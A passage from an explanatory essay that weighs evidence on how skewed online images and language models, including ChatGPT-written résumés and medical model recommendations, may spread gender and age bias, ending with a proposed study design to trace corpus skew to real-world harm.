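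The experiment is good evidence that pictures can shift what people report about jobs, at least briefly. It is weaker evidence about the effect of skewed pictures, because no group saw a set with equal numbers of women and men. Participants also chose which pictures to upload, so the high correlation between their uploads and their ratings (0.79) may partly reflect what they already believed. A stronger association between a job and a gender can also be accurate, since most nurses, for example, are women. Finally, the experiment measured adults' beliefs, so it can't show whether a girl who sees mostly male engineers gives up on engineering.

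### Age and hiring

Age is a clearer test of accuracy. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found no systematic age difference between women and men in the American workforce, but online pictures show women as younger. Female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones on the film site IMDb, and 5.4 years younger in Google Images. The gap in Google Images was larger for better-paid occupations, but the correlation was weak, at 0.11.

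In an experiment with 459 people, searching for images of occupations strengthened this age bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences. Hiring preferences are closer to allocative harm than beliefs about who does a job, but the participants were not making real hiring decisions. Delecourt told Walsh, who wrote about the research for the University of California, that such distortions "could be widening gaps in the labor market". That is a reasonable inference, but the experiment did not measure those gaps.

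According to Nature Asia, the researchers also had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 male and female names. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, and when it rated the résumés, it scored older men above women. The two results are connected because ChatGPT also gave the women less experience. Rating a less experienced candidate lower is not necessarily unfair, so the unfairness may have entered when ChatGPT wrote the résumés. A tester could isolate bias in screening by giving the model identical résumés with different names. The experiment also involved no real applicants, and it predates the current versions of ChatGPT, which may behave differently.

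The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes a study by Andreadis and colleagues in which GPT recommended urgent care more often to older people. The difference would be an allocative harm if younger patients with the same needs received worse advice. It could also be sound medicine, since the same symptom can be more dangerous at 80 than at 20. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which patients needed urgent care.

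### From a corpus to an injured person

None of these studies traces a skew in a training corpus through to harm to people. The pronoun-swapping experiments described earlier changed the corpus but tested the models only on benchmarks. The image-search experiments measured effects on people but used pictures from Google. Le Jeune and colleagues examined recent models, but not the models' training data or their effect on readers.

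Combining results from separate studies is risky, because correlations shrink with each step from dataset to harm. Women's share of the training pictures explained 64% of the variance in one image generator's output, a correlation of 0.8. Suppose a model's associations then correlated at 0.43 with its behaviour on a task, as in the biography experiment. If each step depended only on the one before it, the corpus would correlate with the behaviour at 0.8 × 0.43, or 0.34, and explain about 12% of its variance. The correlation with harm would be lower still. The real figures could be higher, because later training data often contains the same skew as the original corpus.

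For a direct test, researchers would train two models that differed only in the skew of their data, randomly assign people to use one or the other for some ordinary purpose, such as career advice, and compare what the two groups went on to do. If 10% of the women using one model and 12% of those using the other later applied for engineering jobs, the study would need about 3,800 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would be roughly 18 times as many people as finished the 2024 image-search experiment.
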